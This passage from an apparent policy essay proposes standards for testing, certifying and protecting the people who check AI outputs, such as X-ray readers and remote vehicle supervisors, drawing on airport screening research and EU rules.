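| 29 | 0 | 5% | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
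| 61 | 2 | 5% | 41% | 98% |

The longest of these tests is probably the best choice, because excellent readers rarely fail it. If the hospital adds two planted errors a day to the reader's normal work, the test takes about 31 working days. Adding two correct drafts a day, also from stored cases, would show how often the reader rejects good results. The software has to keep all the stored cases out of real patients' records.

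> Illustrative clause: In a test run during normal work, the reader shall reject at least 59 of 61 planted errors and at most 6 of 61 correct drafts from stored cases. The deployer shall not tell the reader when the test is running or which cases are part of it.

### What airports have learned from planted errors

Airports have long experience with this kind of test, because a screener may never see a real bomb. Many use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report it, the software displays a message saying that the threat was artificial, and the screener checks the bag again without the inserted picture. Airports typically insert these pictures into the images of 1 to 4 per cent of bags.

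Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores on the artificial threats with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past security. Screeners with higher scores were more likely to catch the real items. The odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in score.

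However, the screeners caught only 79 per cent of the covert items, less than expected from their scores on the artificial ones. An earlier study had found that about a third of the artificial images looked unrealistic. A hospital should therefore expect a reader who catches 90 per cent of planted errors to catch somewhat fewer natural ones. Real mistakes the system has made on past X-rays would be better test material than errors typed in by a programmer.

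The airport's average score rose during the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or came to recognise the images. As more screeners approached a perfect score, the test distinguished less well between them. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90 per cent. Under the European Commission's rules, software that shows a screener a complete stored image of a bag should not normally show that screener the same image again within 12 months. A hospital that ran the 61-error test twice a year would need about 250 stored cases to follow that rule.

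Ranking people takes more planted errors than checking whether each one passes a threshold. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual, and reaching that level took an average of 214 artificial threats per screener. The hospital therefore shouldn't use 61 planted errors to decide which of two passing readers deserves a bonus.

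The researchers could not calculate false alarms from the airport's data, which was a serious gap. The system counted how often screeners rejected ordinary bags, but many of those bags broke other rules, such as those on liquids. Complete stored cases avoid this problem because the examiner already knows which drafts are correct.

Planting two errors a day would also make errors about 40 times as common as usual, so the score may overstate how well the reader does during the rest of the year. The hospital could reduce this problem by planting a few errors all year, which would also keep readers in practice.

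### Staffing and workload

A good test score means little if the reader normally has to work much faster than during the test. The simplest protection is to make the pace used in the test the legal maximum.

> Illustrative clause: A reader shall check no more drafts per hour than they did in the last performance test they passed. If more drafts arrive, the deployer shall call in another qualified reader or postpone non-urgent drafts.

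This works for tasks that can wait, but not for vehicles that need help at unpredictable times. Suppose one remote supervisor is responsible for 15 vehicles, and each needs three minutes of help every two hours. The supervisor is then busy for 45 of every 120 minutes, or 37.5 per cent of the time. If requests arrive at random, roughly one in three will come while the supervisor is helping another vehicle.

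If heavy snow makes each vehicle request help every 20 minutes, the supervisor receives 45 minutes of work every 20 minutes, which is 225 per cent of one person's time. After an hour the supervisor is 75 minutes behind. Three supervisors could just about handle the work, each busy 75 per cent of the time, but some vehicles would still have to wait when several requested help at once.

A vehicle profile should limit the time a supervisor spends on requests and the wait for an answer in the busiest hour, rather than the number of vehicles per supervisor, because fifteen vehicles is comfortable in one case and impossible in the other.

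An illustrative clause could read, "In the busiest hour the deployer can reasonably foresee, requests shall occupy each supervisor for no more than 60 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent of requests shall receive an answer within one minute. If the deployer cannot meet these limits, it shall take vehicles out of service."

### Fitness for duty

A reader who passed the test may still be exhausted on a night months later. Medical examinations like those for reactor operators would cover eyesight and serious illness, but tiredness and boredom are probably larger risks for someone who checks similar pictures all day. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually moved to another position after about 20 minutes at the X-ray machine.

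X-ray readers may be able to concentrate for longer. The hospital could test this by comparing how many planted errors its readers catch in the first and last hours of a shift. A profile could start with a cautious limit and let hospitals relax it if their data support doing so.

A clause on breaks could read, "A reader shall take a break of at least 15 minutes after two hours of checking drafts. A reader who is too tired or ill to continue shall be free to stop without losing pay for that shift."

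The sentence on pay matters because readers who lose money by admitting they are tired will seldom admit it.

### Testing again, and after an update

Skills and systems change, so a certificate needs an end date. The European Commission's airport rules are again a tested model. An employer evaluates each screener every six months, tells the screener the results and uses them to plan further training. People who operate X-ray equipment also have to renew their certification at least every three years.

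The six-monthly evaluation would suit X-ray readers. It should also include some cases without the system's drafts, to help distinguish weak reading skills from automation bias, because the two need different training. Bauer cites a study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. More practice in reading scans might not have prevented those errors.

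> Illustrative clause: Each reader shall pass the performance test every six months and shall interpret 50 stored X-rays without AI once a year. A reader who fails the performance test shall not check drafts alone until the reader has retrained and passed.

Retesting people at a fixed interval isn't enough if the provider replaces the model between tests. Bisconti and Galisai recommend that providers set a documented rule in advance for which changes require a new evaluation of the system. The same rule could determine when people need a new test. It should refer to the types of error the system makes as well as its accuracy.

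This comparison needs many X-rays because serious errors are rare. If there is one serious error in every 2,000 X-rays, the provider would need about 100,000 stored X-rays to see 50 errors from each version. A large provider can do this but a hospital can't, so the duty has to fall on the provider.

> An illustrative clause could read, "Before releasing a new version, the provider shall run it and the previous version on the same stored cases and list any types of serious error that are new or more common. Each reader shall train on these errors before using the new version and shall begin a new performance test on the first day of use."

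### Records and incident reports

Investigators can't tell whether the system, the reader or an impossible workload caused a missed tumour unless someone recorded the circumstances. For remote biometric identification, Bisconti and Galisai want logs to identify the people who confirmed each match. They also suggest that standards could require time synchronisation and protection against tampering. A hospital's log needs similar detail, plus the reader's workload at the time.

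Logs can't reveal errors that nobody has noticed. Horvitz and colleagues suggest having a second expert examine a subset of cases, which tests the person and the AI system together. A random sample is an inefficient way to find rare errors. If the reader catches 90 per cent of the system's errors, one accepted draft in 20,000 contains a serious error, so a sample of 1,000 would have about a one in twenty chance of including one. The hospital would learn more by reviewing patients who were diagnosed with lung cancer within a year of a normal result.

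> Illustrative clause: For every draft, the deployer shall record the system's version, the draft, the reader's identity and decision, the time taken and the number of drafts waiting. The deployer shall report to the provider within three days any serious error that reached a patient's record, and shall report monthly any serious errors that readers caught.

The provider could draw on the monthly reports for training cases. Other hospitals could use them to learn what to look for before the same error reaches one of their patients.

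### Who certifies

Neither the hospital nor the system's provider should have the final say on whether a reader passes. A hospital that is short of readers has a reason to pass a weak one, and the provider has a reason to want few failures, because too many would suggest that its system is hard to supervise.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) deals with this problem for airport security staff. Since 1 January 2026, certification has meant a formal finding, by or on behalf of the national authority, that a person has completed the training and is competent to do the assigned job. X-ray equipment operators must pass a theory test or panel interview, a practical test and a standardised image test. An institute that certifies for the authority must be fully independent of the companies that employ security staff and of the instructors who train them.

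As an exception, a certified instructor may run practical tests if the authority has approved the test, receives the results and checks the quality regularly. People who don't renew their certification within a reasonable time, normally no more than three months, lose the right to do the job.

X-ray readers could have a similar system, with the hospital running the test and an outside body holding the results. That body could be a health authority, a professional society or a certification body accredited under ISO/IEC 17024.

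> Illustrative clause: A body independent of the deployer, the provider and the trainers shall approve the performance test, receive every reader's results and decide whether to issue, renew or withdraw certificates. The deployer may run the test.

Hospitals could use such a standard before the AI Act's oversight duties apply to medical devices in 2028. Bauer observes that until the high-risk duties begin, contracts will determine whether the human fallback is real, if anything does. An insurer could require a hospital to use certified readers as a condition of cover, and a hospital could refuse to buy a system that comes without test cases.

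### Would it cost too much?

Planted errors weaken Lohn's argument that examining every operator in depth would cost too much, because the test takes place during ordinary work and software scores it. Four extra cases a day, at just under five minutes each, add 19 minutes to an eight-hour shift. Two 31-day tests a year would take each reader about 20 hours.

The benefit depends on how much readers improve. Someone who checks 22,000 drafts a year meets about 11 serious errors, and misses about three of them if they catch 70 per cent, or one if they catch 90 per cent. If testing and retraining produced that improvement, each reader would miss about two fewer serious errors a year. Twenty hours seems a modest amount of time to spend on that, but nobody has shown that testing X-ray readers in this way would improve them so much.

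The cost of preparing test cases is a more serious objection. Experts have to agree on the right answer for each case, and a small hospital can't afford that. A shared national collection would spread the expense, and providers could contribute cases from their own development tests.

Cost is a much stronger objection where errors do little harm. A shop that uses AI to sort customers' emails doesn't need an outside certifier or a 61-error test. It should still decide who watches the system, let that person stop it, and record what goes wrong, all of which cost very little.

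### Will the next model make the rules outdated?

The list of known failures and the training cases would date quickly, because a new model can make the list wrong and the cases useless. They belong in documents separate from the standard, which the provider updates with each version. The rules on authority, fitness for duty, records and independent certification would stay valid through almost any technical change, as with existing licences. The workload limits would mostly stay valid too, though a better system may justify a faster pace.

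The same performance test method can be used after an update if the planted errors come from the current version, but frequent updates would make the test hard to finish. A reader who meets two planted errors a day needs 31 working days for the full test. If the provider releases a version every month, the reader will have met only about 42 before the next release. The hospital could plant four a day and finish in 16 days, or combine the results from two versions that make much the same errors. If neither is possible, the provider is changing the system faster than anyone can show that people are able to supervise it, and so has a good reason to release updates less often.

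A larger change would be a system that no longer produces separate drafts, such as an agent that orders further scans and books appointments by itself. The profile would then need a new task analysis and a new test, although the hooks in the horizontal standard could stay the same.

### Who takes the blame?

A certificate could make it easier to blame the person who holds it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility for an accident can fall on someone who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in a "moral crumple zone" the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

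One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. The operators did make the accident worse, but other people had created the conditions for their mistakes.

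Elish also discusses a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, caused at least six massive overdoses. The display wrongly indicated that the machine had not delivered a dose, so technicians repeated the treatment. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that this delay is one reason the press blamed the computer.

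She warns that certifying technology can add to the problem, because once an authority has approved the machine, the person appears to be the only part that can fail. Certifying the person as well could make this worse. A hospital might argue that a reader who had passed a demanding test must have been careless to miss a tumour.

That argument fails because a standard that requires a 90 per cent hit rate allows readers to miss up to one error in ten. A reader who just meets the standard will miss about one serious error a year. The hospital and the provider knew this when they chose the threshold, and they should answer for those misses.

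> Illustrative clause: The deployer shall not treat a missed error as misconduct unless its records show that the reader had the time, information and authority that this standard requires, and failed to use them.

With such a clause, every element can be kept despite this objection, but some should not be adopted alone. A performance test without workload limits and records would give an employer evidence against its staff and leave them nothing to defend themselves with. The duty to record the queue is probably the reader's best protection, because the record can show that 60 drafts were waiting when the reader missed the tumour.

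### Should the effort go into the system instead?

Many engineers would rather improve the AI system than examine the people who watch it, and they have a good case. If the provider halves the system's serious errors, the number that reach patients falls as much as if every reader caught 95 per cent of them instead of 90. A better system also helps every hospital that uses it at once, and fatigue doesn't affect its performance. Horvitz and colleagues likewise warn designers against relying on people as a failsafe.

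If an AI system is safe without human intervention, most of an operator standard is unnecessary. The NRC reached a similar conclusion about reactors that need no human action in an accident. Someone would still need the authority and enough training to stop the AI system, and would have to record failures. The performance test, workload limits and outside certifier are justified only if the provider's safety case depends on the reader catching errors.

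Better design doesn't remove the need to test in those cases. Bisconti and Galisai point out that AI is usually one component of a larger system, whose risk depends partly on how operators interpret its output and how false alarms affect their trust. Accurate systems can also make people less attentive, so an engineer who wants to know whether a new design has helped needs to measure what the readers catch when they use it.

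The same statistics show when a provider has relied on people too much. To prove a hit rate of 95 per cent, a reader must catch 59 planted errors in a row; to prove 99 per cent, 299. At two planted errors a day, the longer test would take about 150 working days, and even a reader who catches 99 per cent of errors would almost certainly miss at least one. A provider whose safety case depends on a reader that reliable should redesign the system.
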